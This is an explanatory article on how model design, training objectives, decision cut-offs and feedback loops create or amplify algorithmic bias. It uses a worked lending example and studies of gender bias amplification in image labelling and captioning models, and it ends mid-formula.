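# How model design, training objectives and feedback loops create or worsen algorithmic bias

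## How a model can add bias that its data does not contain

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats or serves groups of people that people judge to be unfair or harmful. The difference itself, before any such judgement, is a disparity. If a bank approves 80% of applicants from one group and 40% from another, the disparity in approvals is 40 percentage points. Usage varies, and Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, applies the term "algorithmic bias" to inaccurate or otherwise disparate performance as well as to unjust treatment.

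Most of these systems use machine learning. Developers give a program many past cases with known answers, and the program produces a model, a formula that turns facts about a new case into a prediction. A model that learns from a record of unequal treatment tends to repeat it. In *What is algorithmic bias?*, an IBM explainer, Jonker and Rogers (2024) attribute this problem to how people collect and code the data. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) list seven sources of harm, three of which concern the making of the data. The other four arise later, when developers and users build, test and apply the model.

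The running example is a loan-approval system. A lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B, and wants a model to help it decide who gets a loan.

### Target, labels and features

The lender must first decide what to predict. It wants to know who is creditworthy, but no record shows that, so it needs a proxy target, which is a measurable quantity that the model predicts instead. Two columns in its files look suitable. One shows whether the borrower repaid in full, and the other shows whether they made every payment on time.

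Suppose that many people in group B have irregular incomes and pay late but in full. Of the 1,000 borrowers in group B, 600 repaid in full, and 450 of those never paid late. The base rate, meaning the share of a group for which the outcome is true, is therefore 60% if the target is full repayment and 45% if it is full repayment on time. In group A, where most people draw a monthly salary, the figures are 80% and 76%. The gap between the groups is therefore 20 points with the first target and 31 with the second, even though the data is correct for both.

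The entries in the chosen column are the labels, the "right answers" the model learns from. Adding more labeled records fixes some faults but not others. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women, and who improves it by adding records of more female patients. A colleague adds more women to the data for a hiring model, but it doesn't improve, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and more of these ratings contain the same prejudice.

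Features are the facts about each applicant that the model receives, such as income, debts, occupation and length of credit history. Leaving out group membership does not remove that information from the data if other features, such as postcode, are correlated with it. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders check for discrimination for *The Fair Lending Model*. Some lenders sort possible features into red (forbidden), yellow (needs study) and green (clearly related to credit) lists.

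Smaller decisions about features, such as how to fill gaps in credit histories, can also add bias. A common method is to insert a typical value, which makes reliable and unreliable payers with gaps look alike. If gaps are more common in group B, the model loses more of the information it needs to tell people in that group apart.

### Training on average error

The developers next choose a type of model and a loss function, which measures how wrong each prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A lender may want to penalize some mistakes more than others, since a default costs it the money it lent, while refusing a good customer costs it only the interest. As the penalty for defaults increases, the model approves fewer applicants, and the extra refusals fall mostly on whichever group has more applicants near the borderline.

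The type of model can also affect bias. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which covers choosing between lending models, random forests, which combine many decision trees, showed larger disparities than other types. On some measures, White applicants were the disadvantaged group. Evidence on whether more complex models widen gaps is mixed. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites research by Fuster and colleagues in which machine-learning credit models were more accurate on average than traditional scoring but had larger racial disparities. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) reviews research that found, in a large UK credit dataset, better accuracy with no systematic loss of fairness across subgroups.

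Standard training then looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. This is empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" is the expected loss, and "empirical" means that developers estimate it from examples. The average loss is the objective here, the quantity that training minimises. As *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) sets out, the overall risk is the sum of each group's risk multiplied by that group's share of the population. For the lender:

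overall error = 0.9 × (error in group A) + 0.1 × (error in group B)

Suppose the developers are choosing between two models. Model 1 is wrong about 10% of group A and 30% of group B, for an overall error rate of 12%. Model 2 is wrong about 12% of group A and 15% of group B, for an overall error rate of 12.3%. Over 10,000 borrowers, Model 1 makes 1,200 mistakes and Model 2 makes 1,230, so empirical risk minimisation selects Model 1, even though Model 2 would halve the error in group B. Because group A is nine times larger, a one-point improvement for group A lowers the overall error rate as much as a nine-point improvement for group B. A developer who instead compared worst-group error, the error rate in whichever group the model serves worst, would choose Model 2, because its worst-group error is 15% and Model 1's is 30%.

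However, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation* includes a proof that switching from the model with the lowest overall risk (here, Model 1) to any model with different group errors makes at least one group worse off. In this example, group A does worse by two points. The proof compares models within a fixed set of candidates, so better features or a more suitable type of model may still help group B without making anyone worse off.

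The model also has fewer examples of small groups to learn from. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40, about 5% of whom might be pregnant. Even if the sample is representative, the model will probably be less reliable for those 5%. How much this matters depends on how far the groups differ. Suppose an employment gap predicts default in group A, while in group B it usually reflects seasonal work and predicts nothing. If the model can attach only one weight to employment gaps, that weight will be close to the right one for group A. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) describes the same effect in a mathematical setting, where standard training brings the model closer to the majority's pattern as the minority's share of the training data falls.

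A model can do badly on rare outcomes for the same reason it does badly on small groups. If 2% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 98% accurate but useless to the lender. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (2023) makes the general point that the error on a rare class need not be small, because it contributes almost nothing to overall risk. The usual remedy is to give rare outcomes or small groups more weight in training. If the lender counted groups A and B equally, the average error would be 20% for Model 1 and 13.5% for Model 2, so training would favour Model 2.

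Developers can repeat the problem in testing if they compare finished models by overall accuracy, which applies the nine-to-one weighting a second time. A few of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described a more thorough search, in which their firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best. Model 2 would pass that test. Most interviewees reported a cruder method of removing one feature at a time and retraining.

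### From scores to decisions

The finished model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the person will repay. The scores are calibrated if they match actual repayment rates, so that about 90 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.9 repay. To turn scores into yes-or-no decisions, the lender needs a cut-off.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and the model gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.4, both perfectly calibrated in both groups. The lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5.

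| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 0.9 | 800 (720 would repay) | 400 (360 would repay) |
| Applicants with a score of 0.4 | 200 (80 would repay) | 600 (240 would repay) |
| Base rate of repayment | 80% | 60% |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 80 of 800, or 10% | 240 of 600, or 40% |
| False-positive rate | 80 of 200, or 40% | 40 of 400, or 10% |

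A "positive" in this table is a prediction that the applicant will repay. Among people who would repay, the false-negative rate is the share the lender refuses. Among people who would default, the false-positive rate is the share the lender approves. Applicants have most reason to worry about false negatives, and the lender is four times as likely to refuse a good payer in group B as one in group A.

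The average score is 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, which matches the difference in repayment, but the gap in approvals is twice as large. The cut-off rejects applicants with a 40% chance of repayment just as it would reject those with no chance, and group B has three times as many applicants with that score. A cut-off of 0.3 would approve everyone and close the approval gap, but defaults would rise from 120 to 600. The lender, rather than the model, has to decide how to weigh the approval gap against the extra defaults.

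When the outcome being predicted is more common in one group than another, an imperfect model generally cannot make equally reliable predictions for each group and also have the same false-positive and false-negative rates for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces this result to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US officials use in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. One side judged the tool by how reliable its predictions were for each group, and the other by its error rates.

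### Deployment and retraining

Once the model is in use, applicants may differ from those in the old records, and loan officers may follow some recommendations and override others. Suresh and Guttag warn that a system can do well in isolated tests and still cause harm when decision-makers interpret its output.

The lender's decisions also determine what it can learn next. It sees whether approved applicants repay, but a refused applicant leaves no repayment record. If wages rise in the district where much of group B lives, and applicants who score 0.4 now have a 70% chance of repaying, the lender will still refuse them. When it retrains the model a year later, its new records contain none of these people, so the outdated score remains. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs change the data or behaviour that determine its later outputs. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal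 Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a related loop in credit scoring, in which scores affect who receives loans, loans shape people's repayment histories, and those histories affect later scores. Baumann also points out that most fairness criteria are applied to a system at a single moment, which is a poor way to detect a gap that grows over several rounds.

### Four ways to add to a disparity

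Some of the lender's disparity may come from past lending. If loan officers once charged group B higher interest, and the higher payments pushed more people into default, then a model that matches the records perfectly will reproduce those effects. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias and note that it can arise even when the data are correctly measured and sampled. A model can also add to the disparity it inherits, in four main ways.

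Bias amplification occurs when a model's predictions associate group and outcome more strongly than its training data does. The cut-off in the table amplifies bias by turning a 20-point difference in repayment into a 40-point difference in approvals, even though the data and scores contain no errors.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, most past customers of one bank branch may have worked for a large, stable employer, so that applying through that branch was correlated with repayment. A model can easily learn to rely on the branch, but this correlation fails for applicants who live elsewhere or who apply after the employer has closed. A core feature, such as income relative to debt, is relevant to repayment wherever the lender uses the model. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer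 Vision* (Dehdashtian, He et al., 2024) similarly distinguishes inherent relations from spurious ones. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because deleting a core feature removes information the lender needs.

A badly chosen objective is a measurable goal that is a poor proxy for the real one. The lender that trains its model to predict punctual payment may get very accurate predictions, but it will keep refusing people in group B who would have repaid in full. Its accuracy tests will not detect this problem, because they use the same target.

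Unlike the other three, feedback takes time to add bias. A model may show a small disparity at launch and a large one after several rounds of retraining, as its earlier decisions filter the records it is retrained on.

One lender can have all of these problems at once. It trains its model to predict punctual payment, which widens the apparent gap between the groups from 20 points to 31. The model relies on the branch where people apply. The cut-off turns a moderate difference in scores into a larger difference in approvals, and the people refused are missing from next year's data. Lowering the cut-off would get more of group B approved, but the model would still count late payers as failures. Correcting the target would not recover the missing records. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) criticises fairness work in practice for often only enforcing one arbitrarily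 chosen metric, and argues for looking for the cause among the many design choices behind a model. It also reports that finding the cause this way is difficult, even for people with specialised training.

### When a disparity counts as unfair

Whether the lender in the table treats group B unfairly is a moral question, and people who agree on every figure can answer it differently. One person might defend the lender because a score of 0.9 or 0.4 means the same for everyone and the same cut-off applies to all. Another might object that 40% of the good payers in group B go without a loan, compared with 10% in group A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that both can appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. They disagree about whether the like cases are applicants with the same score or applicants who would repay.

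At one lender that Black and colleagues describe, staff compare a model's predictions with each group's historical default rate and treat the model as low-risk if it does not widen the existing gap between groups. That test may catch a disparity that the model adds, but it does not flag one that the model inherits from its data. Other firms look for a less discriminatory alternative, although an executive may still decide that it is not worth the cost.

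A change in the law can affect whether a lender is liable for a disparity, even if the measured disparity stays the same. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a lender may be liable for a practice that produces an unjustified disparity, even if it never intended to discriminate. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued a rule that removed this "effects test" from its regulation on equal credit. The agency takes the view, on its *12 CFR Part 1002* page, that the underlying statute does not recognise such liability. Courts have consistently found that it does, according to Black and colleagues. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

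## Image labelling systems that exaggerated gender stereotypes

Researchers first measured bias amplification in software that labels what a photograph shows, such as the activity, the objects, and whether the person is a man or a woman. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compared the labels that two of these systems gave to new photographs with the labels they were trained on. Men made up 33% of the cooks in the training photographs, but one system labelled only 16% of the cooks in new photographs as men.

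### How the 2017 study measured amplification

One system learned from imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with the activity and the people and things involved. After dropping activities that aren't about people, such as wagging, Zhao and colleagues had 212 activities and about 60,000 images. The other system learned from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. COCO has no gender labels, so the researchers searched its captions for the words "man" and "woman". They kept 66 objects that often appear with people. "Gender" here means only whether an annotator or caption writer saw a man or a woman.

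Both systems predict gender together with the activity or the objects. They score how well each label fits the image and how well pairs of labels go together, then output the combination with the highest total. The pair scores help the systems identify details that are hard to make out, such as a blurry spatula in a cooking scene. But if most cooks in the training data are women, the same scores also make the systems more likely to label a blurry cook "woman".

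For each activity or object, the researchers took whichever gender made up more than half of the people in the training images, and calculated:

amplification = (that gender's share in the predictions) − (its share in the training data)

For cooking, the amplification is 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. This was unusually high, as the average on the test images was 0.042 for imSitu and 0.040 for COCO, or about four percentage points. On a separate set of images used during development, 46% of activities and 66% of objects showed some amplification. It was larger where the training data was more lopsided, averaging 0.072 for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the people. However, some fairly mild imbalances also grew sharply. For example, men were 40% of the people serving food or drink in the training data but 12% in the predictions.

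### Why choosing the likeliest answer exaggerates a majority

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a system has 100 cooking photographs that it cannot tell apart, and 67 of them show women. If it answers "woman" every time, it is right 67 times. If it answers at random in proportion to the data, saying "woman" 67% of the time, it is right about 56 times, because 0.67 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.56. More generally, if it answers "woman" with probability q, its expected accuracy is:

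0.67q + 0.33(1 − q) = 0.33 + 0.34q

This is highest when q is 1. A system built to maximise accuracy will therefore label every cook a woman, so a 67% majority in the data becomes 100% in the predictions. As with the lender's cut-off, the exaggeration comes from turning a probability into a single label.

Real photographs contain clues to gender, so the effect is usually smaller. If gender were obvious in half of the cooking photographs and impossible to tell in the other half, the system would label 83.5% of the cooks as women. That is close to the 84% that Zhao and colleagues measured, although the match doesn't prove that their photographs divided this way.

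Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, proved a more general result for simple data in which the features follow bell curves and are independent of one another within each class. Even the most accurate possible classifier for such data predicts the more common class more often than it occurs. The size of this excess depends only on how common that class is and how well the features separate it from the other. If 75% of cases belong to the common class and the class averages are half a standard deviation apart, the classifier picks the common class almost every time. The excess disappears if the classes are equally common. Otherwise, developers can't remove it without losing accuracy.

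The same researchers also found a kind of bias that developers can remove. When training data was scarce, standard training gave too much weight to weak clues. If more of these clues pointed to one class than the other, the model over-predicted that class even when the two were equally common. Deleting the clues responsible reduced the bias without hurting accuracy, and removed 95% of it in a model that predicts whether annotators called a face "attractive".

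Hard decisions probably account for most of the amplification in one system tested on imSitu, but not all of it. If they were the only cause, the system's probabilities would match the training data and only its final labels would be skewed. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, found amplification of 0.097 in the final labels and 0.032 in the probabilities. When they adjusted the probabilities until the average amplification in them was close to zero, the figure for the final labels fell only to 0.067. They suspected that the amplification not caused by hard decisions came from fitting the training examples too closely, but left the question open.

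Newer image models often work the same way. Under greedy decoding, a model that answers in words picks the most probable option at each step. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) sets out conditions under which this beats random sampling for models that answer questions about images. One is that the model gives high probability to its top answer and low probability to the others, and is well calibrated. These conditions concern answer quality, and greedy decoding can still exaggerate a majority when they are met.

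### Correcting the labels afterwards

Zhao and colleagues tried to fix the problem without retraining the model. They required men's predicted share of each activity to be within five percentage points of their share in the training data. For cooking, that meant between 28% and 38%. The program labelled all the test images as usual and checked the shares. If too few cooks were men, it lowered the score for "cooking" with "woman" relative to "cooking" with "man" and labelled everything again, for up to 100 rounds. Labels changed first on the images where the two scores were closest.

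| | imSitu, before | imSitu, after | COCO, before | COCO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average amplification | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| Activities or objects outside the five-point margin | 149 | 102 | 38 | 16 |
| Performance on the labelling task | 24.14% | 24.01% | 45.40% | 45.38% |

The correction removed 40% to 50% of the average amplification with almost no loss in performance. But the share of cooks labelled as men rose only from 16% to 20%, and most activities that had been outside the margin remained outside it. The method also needs a large batch of images at once and assumes that new photographs have the same mix of men and women as the old ones. Because performance did not improve, the changed labels were probably wrong about as often as the ones they replaced. The method makes the totals more representative, but it may not help the person in any particular photograph.

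*Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) later applied the same correction to a different model, with worse results. On COCO, the correction raised the model's score from −0.006, which indicates no amplification, to 0.038. On imSitu, it lowered the score from 0.025 to −0.014, but average precision, a measure of labelling quality, fell from 67% to 55%.

A much simpler fix did better on the original COCO predictions. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, noticed that the system had labelled 75.6% of the images as showing men, when the true figure was 71.2%. They moved the cut-off for "man" until the system predicted men about as often as they appeared in the data, which reduced average amplification from 0.040 to 0.001.

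This suggests that one badly placed cut-off caused much of the measured effect, but it is weaker evidence that the stereotypes had disappeared. An average near zero can result from large positive scores for some objects and large negative scores for others. A new cut-off also would not help with the 100 indistinguishable photographs, because they all have the same score and would change label together. Wang and Russakovsky also had reasons to distrust the 2017 score itself.

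### Ovens and keyboards

COCO has about two and a half times as many images of men as of women, so men are the majority for most objects. Men appear in 56% of the oven photographs, so ovens are classed as associated with men under the 2017 score. But men are about 71% of the people in the whole collection, so they appear with ovens less often than expected. The trained system exaggerated this pattern, reducing men's share of the oven images by ten points in its labels. This gave ovens a 2017 score of −0.10, which looks like a reduction in bias even though the system had strengthened the link between women and ovens.

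Men's share of the keyboard images rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The system may have been adding keyboards to photographs of men or labelling people with keyboards as men. The 2017 score can't distinguish between these errors because it uses only predicted labels.

Wang and Russakovsky used the true labels to separate errors in predicting gender from errors in detecting objects. Among photographs of men, the system reported a keyboard in 0.20%, when 0.32% actually contained one, so it was missing keyboards. Among photographs that did contain a keyboard, it labelled 78% of the people as men, when 70% actually were. The exaggeration came from the gender predictor, so work on the object detector would not have fixed it.

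### A score with a direction

Wang and Russakovsky proposed a replacement that measures the two kinds of error separately. The group-to-task score covers cases where a person's group affects the predicted activity or object. To calculate it:

1. For each group and task, check whether they occur together more often than they would by chance, given how common each one is.
2. Take the share of the group's images that the model labels with the task, and subtract the share that really show it.
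3. If the group and task occur together no more often than chance, reverse the sign.
4. Average the results over all pairs of group and task.

Conversely, the task-to-group score takes images that actually show the task and compares the share the model assigns to each group with the true share.

Suppose a collection has 40 photographs of women and 40 of men, and the task is to say whether the person is painting.

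| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Really painting | 30 of 40 (75%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Labelled as painting | 36 of 40 (90%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Change | +0.15 | 0 |
| Link with painting in the data | More than chance | Less than chance |
| Contribution to the score | +0.15 | 0 |

The group-to-task score is (0.15 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.075. If the model had also labelled only 6 of the men as painting, the change for men would be −0.10. The sign is reversed because failing to label men who are painting reinforces the stereotype, as wrongly labelling women as painting does. The change therefore counts as +0.10, and the score rises to 0.125.

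With two groups and one task, the score is half the growth in the gap between the groups, which here widens from 50 points to 65. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of schoolwork by English learners, uses the full growth instead. It takes the gap in high scores between these students and others in the model's predictions, and subtracts the corresponding gap in the labelled data.

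To check that the two directions differ, Wang and Russakovsky masked the people in COCO images. Masking leaves less information about gender to influence which objects a model reports, but it makes the model rely more on the objects to predict gender. As the masks covered more of the person, the group-to-task score fell from 0.0009 to −0.0051 and the task-to-group score rose from 0.027 to 0.049. The 2017 score also rose, from 0.010 to 0.019, so someone relying on it alone would have concluded that hiding gender only made bias amplification worse. Wang and Russakovsky point out that there is seldom a good reason to predict gender, and a system that writes "person" instead has no task-to-group amplification.

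Amplification scores also vary between training runs, even when the models are equally accurate. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of model five times each, and the differences in amplification between types were too small to distinguish from chance. Of 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 reported a fairness result without error bars.

### What a score of zero leaves out

If the model in the painting example labelled 30 women and 10 men as painting, its group-to-task score would be zero, but the gap between women and men would still be 50 points. It would also score zero if it picked the wrong 30 women, because the score is based on rates and not on whether each image is labelled correctly.

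A score of zero means that the model matches the associations in its data. That is a sensible standard when the data records facts, such as whether a picture contains a keyboard, but not when it records how people have been treated. Wang and Russakovsky calculated the group-to-task score for COMPAS, the criminal-risk tool, and found almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off. But at every realistic cut-off, the false-positive rate, here the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had rated high-risk, differed greatly between two racial groups. The training labels for COMPAS typically come from arrest records, which have biases of their own.

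Some tasks have no correct labels to compare with, so researchers have to choose a baseline. Wang and Russakovsky measured how strongly a language model that fills in blanks in sentences linked occupations to "he" or "she". For the same model outputs, the task-to-group score was 0.137 if the baseline was an equal split between the pronouns, 0.037 if it was English Wikipedia, and −0.125 if it was US employment figures for 2016.

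The choice of baseline can change what "amplification" means. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares pictures made by AI image generators with the US workforce. Women are 92% of US hair stylists but only 31% of those drawn by one generator, SDXL, and the study counts this 61-point shortfall as amplification. SDXL severely under-represented women, but this weakened the link between women and hairdressing, so the 2017 formula would give a negative score if applied to the same workforce figures.

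Negative scores are hard to interpret. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang give the example of typing in imSitu, where 52% of the people shown typing are women. A negative score for women and typing would mean that the model had left out some of those women, which may itself reinforce a stereotype.

### Does balancing the data help?

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) found that, as a remedy, training on photographs in which each object or activity appears equally often with men and women made almost no difference. The researchers used a measure called leakage, in which a second program, the "attacker", predicts a person's gender from the object labels alone. It does this once with the model's labels and once with the true labels, after the researchers have added enough random errors to make the true labels as inaccurate as the model's. If the attacker does better with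 the model's labels, the model has added information about gender.

The models did not have to predict gender, but an attacker could infer it more accurately from their output than from the true labels. On the full COCO data, the attacker was correct 70.5% of the time using the model's output and 60.5% using the true labels, a difference of 9.9 points. On balanced data, the figures were 63.2% and 52.9%, a difference of 10.4 points. For imSitu, the difference was 20.5 points before balancing and 21.6 after.

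Wang and colleagues think the cause is unlabelled features. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking photographs and are not labelled. A model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the collection, the model will label too many women as cooking.

This explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Balancing cut the COCO training data from about 23,000 images to about 6,000, and the model became less accurate. The attacker also received the model's raw scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels. Raw scores contain more detail, which may explain some of the difference.

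Even so, the result showed a limitation of the older scores, which measure how much a model amplifies an imbalance in the labels and so cannot detect amplification when the labels are balanced. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, trained nine models on balanced imSitu data, and both the 2017 score and the directional score were zero for all nine. Their own measure, which combines leakage with direction, ranked the models in the same order as a separate test of how strongly gender influenced their predictions.

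A drawback of the new measure is that it treats data as unbiased only if every combination of group and outcome is equally common. In an example from Tokas and colleagues, 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 men and 25 women are hired. The hiring rate is 25% for both groups, so the directional score of Wang and Russakovsky shows no association. The newer measure treats the data as biased, and can therefore understate how much bias a model adds. Tokas and colleagues recommend the older score for cases like this one.

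Balancing labels one at a time also misses combinations. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" each appear more often with men, but together they appear more often with women, whom photographers tended to show unloading laundry or dishes. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang designed a score that covers such combinations and ignores plus and minus signs, so opposite errors don't cancel out. On balanced imSitu data, the average task-to-group score for single labels was 0.007 with signs and 0.119 without them. Tokas and colleagues object that a score without signs can't distinguish a model that exaggerates a stereotype from one that weakens it.

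Researchers also disagree about which images to compare. The 2017 score compares predictions on new photographs with labels from the training photographs. If the new photographs include more women cooking, even a perfect system will appear to amplify bias. In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) argue that existing measures fail in this situation, and propose one that separates the bias the model adds from differences between the two sets of photographs.

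### Captions and newer models

Many newer systems describe a photograph in a sentence, which is harder to score than a list of labels because sentences with opposite meanings, such as "he has a ball" and "he does not have a ball", can mention the same gender and object. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, adapted the directional approach to captions and compared 13 captioning models with human caption writers. The group-to-task score was negative for all 13, meaning that gender had less effect on which objects the models mentioned than it had in the human captions. The task-to-group score was positive for eight, meaning that the objects in the scene had more effect on the predicted gender than they had in the human captions. Three of the 13 models were not trained on these human captions, so their scores show only a difference from human writers.

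One of the 13 used Equalizer, a training method meant to improve the gender words in captions. It lowered the task-to-group score slightly, from 0.274 to 0.255, but raised the group-to-task score from −0.437 to −0.089. Nair and colleagues say that Equalizer made group-to-task bias worse, although the score was still below zero. Wang and Russakovsky noticed the same trade-off in individual captions. In one, Equalizer correctly described a person at a market stall as a woman instead of a man, but also mentioned a red dress and an umbrella that were not in the picture.

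Some recent models show hardly any gender gap on the old test images. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested six openly available models on COCO photographs that each show one person. For every model, the rate of wrong gender words differed by less than two percentage points between men and women. This comparison measures errors rather than amplification, and it counts a caption with no gender word as correct, so a model can do well by writing "person".

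The gaps were much larger when the models had to choose a pronoun. Xiang and colleagues showed them pictures of two people, such as a doctor and a patient, and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word in a phrase like "the doctor and". One model's error rate was 45 percentage points higher for women than for men, and another's was 36 points higher for men. On the COCO captions, both models had gaps of about a tenth of a point.

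Examples in the prompt could also reverse the gap. In a similar test that replaced the second person with an object, such as a stethoscope, one model's error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. When its prompt included eight examples showing only women, the rate was 27.2 points higher for men.

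## Controlled experiments on model size, regularisation and training time

The causes of bias amplification are hard to isolate in photographs of people, because gender is correlated with clothing, setting and pose, and researchers cannot adjust these correlations one at a time. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) used artificial groups instead, so that the data could stay the same while the researchers changed a model's size, regularisation or training time.

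### Groups made from inverted images

The researchers used standard collections of small pictures, including Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-100 (animals and everyday objects). They randomly assigned half of the categories to a "positive" class and the rest to a "negative" class, and trained models to tell the two apart. They also inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative, so that inverted pictures formed one group and normal pictures the other. Inversion gives no information about what a picture shows, but it is easy to spot. A network trained only to detect it was right for 100% of the clothing pictures and 96% of those in CIFAR-100.

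A number called ε (epsilon), between 0 and 0.5, sets how strongly group goes with class:

share of positive pictures inverted = 0.5 − ε

share of negative pictures inverted = 0.5 + ε

At ε = 0, inversion carries no information about class, and at ε = 0.5 it reveals the class completely. At ε = 0.3, 20% of positive pictures and 80% of negative ones are inverted. A model that ignored the pictures' content and called every inverted one negative and every other one positive would be right 80% of the time. It would also widen the gap between the groups from 60 points to 100, for a score of 0.2 on the directional group-to-task measure that Hall and colleagues used.

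The trained models amplified the bias at intermediate values of ε, and the amplification generally grew as ε rose, until the bias was almost complete. The models did not amplify the bias at ε = 0. This is only weak evidence that unbiased data is safe, because the same measure was also zero for the nine models that Tokas and colleagues trained on balanced photographs.

### A V-shaped effect of capacity

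A model's capacity is the range of patterns it can fit. Hall and colleagues varied capacity on CIFAR-100 by changing the number of layers (from 8 to 110), the width of the layers, and the amount of weight decay. Weight decay is a form of regularisation that penalises large weights, so more of it reduces capacity. All three experiments gave a V-shaped curve, with the most bias amplification at the lowest and highest capacities.

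The researchers suggest that small models, at one end of the V, rely on inversion because they can extract only easy features. They suggest that large models can extract harder features too, but can still lower their training loss by using inversion to become more confident in predictions they already favour. The high-capacity end of the V is consistent with Jia and colleagues' earlier suspicion that closely fitting the training examples caused part of the amplification in imSitu.

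Bias amplification was lowest with a weight decay of 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, but accuracy was highest at 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. A developer who tuned for accuracy alone would choose a penalty about a third as strong as the one that minimises amplification. As the networks became deeper and wider, accuracy kept rising even after amplification had started to increase, so accuracy scores would not show the increase.

Amplification was highest with intermediate amounts of training data, although accuracy rose steadily as data increased. The researchers trained networks on between 10% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training pictures and kept the number of weight updates the same. With very little data, the networks probably memorised accidental patterns and never learned the link between inversion and class, so a low amplification score can come from a model that has learned very little.

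### The surge early in training

Amplification also varied greatly during training. With ε at 0.3, it was highest early on, declined as accuracy improved, and rose slightly near the end, after the researchers reduced the size of the training steps.

The error rates for each combination of class and group suggest why. The networks quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern, such as inverted pictures from the negative class. They were very inaccurate at first on the exceptions, such as inverted pictures from the positive class, and improved slowly. Using inversion to predict the class was the quickest way to reduce the loss, so the networks learned to do that first. But this gives the wrong answer for 20% of the pictures, so to improve further, the networks had to learn what the pictures showed.

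To test this explanation, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles of class and group. The networks now had to say whether a picture was inverted, and the object in the picture determined its group. Early in training, the networks dampened the bias, because inversion, the easy feature, was now what they had to identify. Early training therefore does not always amplify bias. The dampening mostly disappeared later, as the networks began to use the objects as well.

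A second test varied the difficulty gradually by blending two CIFAR-10 pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, and changing how visible each was. The models dampened the bias when the group picture was faint. Amplification began to rise once the group picture was more visible than the class picture, and became positive as the group picture grew clearer still.

A model is therefore most likely to exaggerate a link with group membership when the group is easier to recognise than the right answer. Developers usually can't control how hard either is to recognise, and they may not be able to measure it, since that can mean building a model to predict race or gender, which many would prefer not to do. They can instead try several model sizes, penalties and training lengths and compare the amplification, although this also requires group labels.

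These experiments isolate the model's contribution unusually well, but they cover only image classifiers with two classes and two groups. They also do not show how large the effects would be with real social groups, which differ in many ways at once.

### A theory based on ridge regression

Hall and colleagues inferred their explanations from experiments. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) instead derived formulas for a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. They define amplification by errors rather than by predicted labels. First, they train a separate model for each group and find the gap between the two models' errors. Then they train one model on everybody and find the gap between its errors on the two groups:

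amplification ratio = (gap with one shared model) ÷ (gap with separate models)

Suppose the separate models have average errors of 4 and 6 on the two groups, and the shared model has errors of 5 and 8. The gap between the groups is 2 with separate models and 3 with the shared model, so the ratio is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that sharing a model has widened the gap.

The theory assumes that the features follow bell curves, and that the right answer is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The groups can differ in the spread of their features, in the true weights and in the amount of noise. The model is a ridge regression, which chooses its weights to minimise:

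average squared error + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

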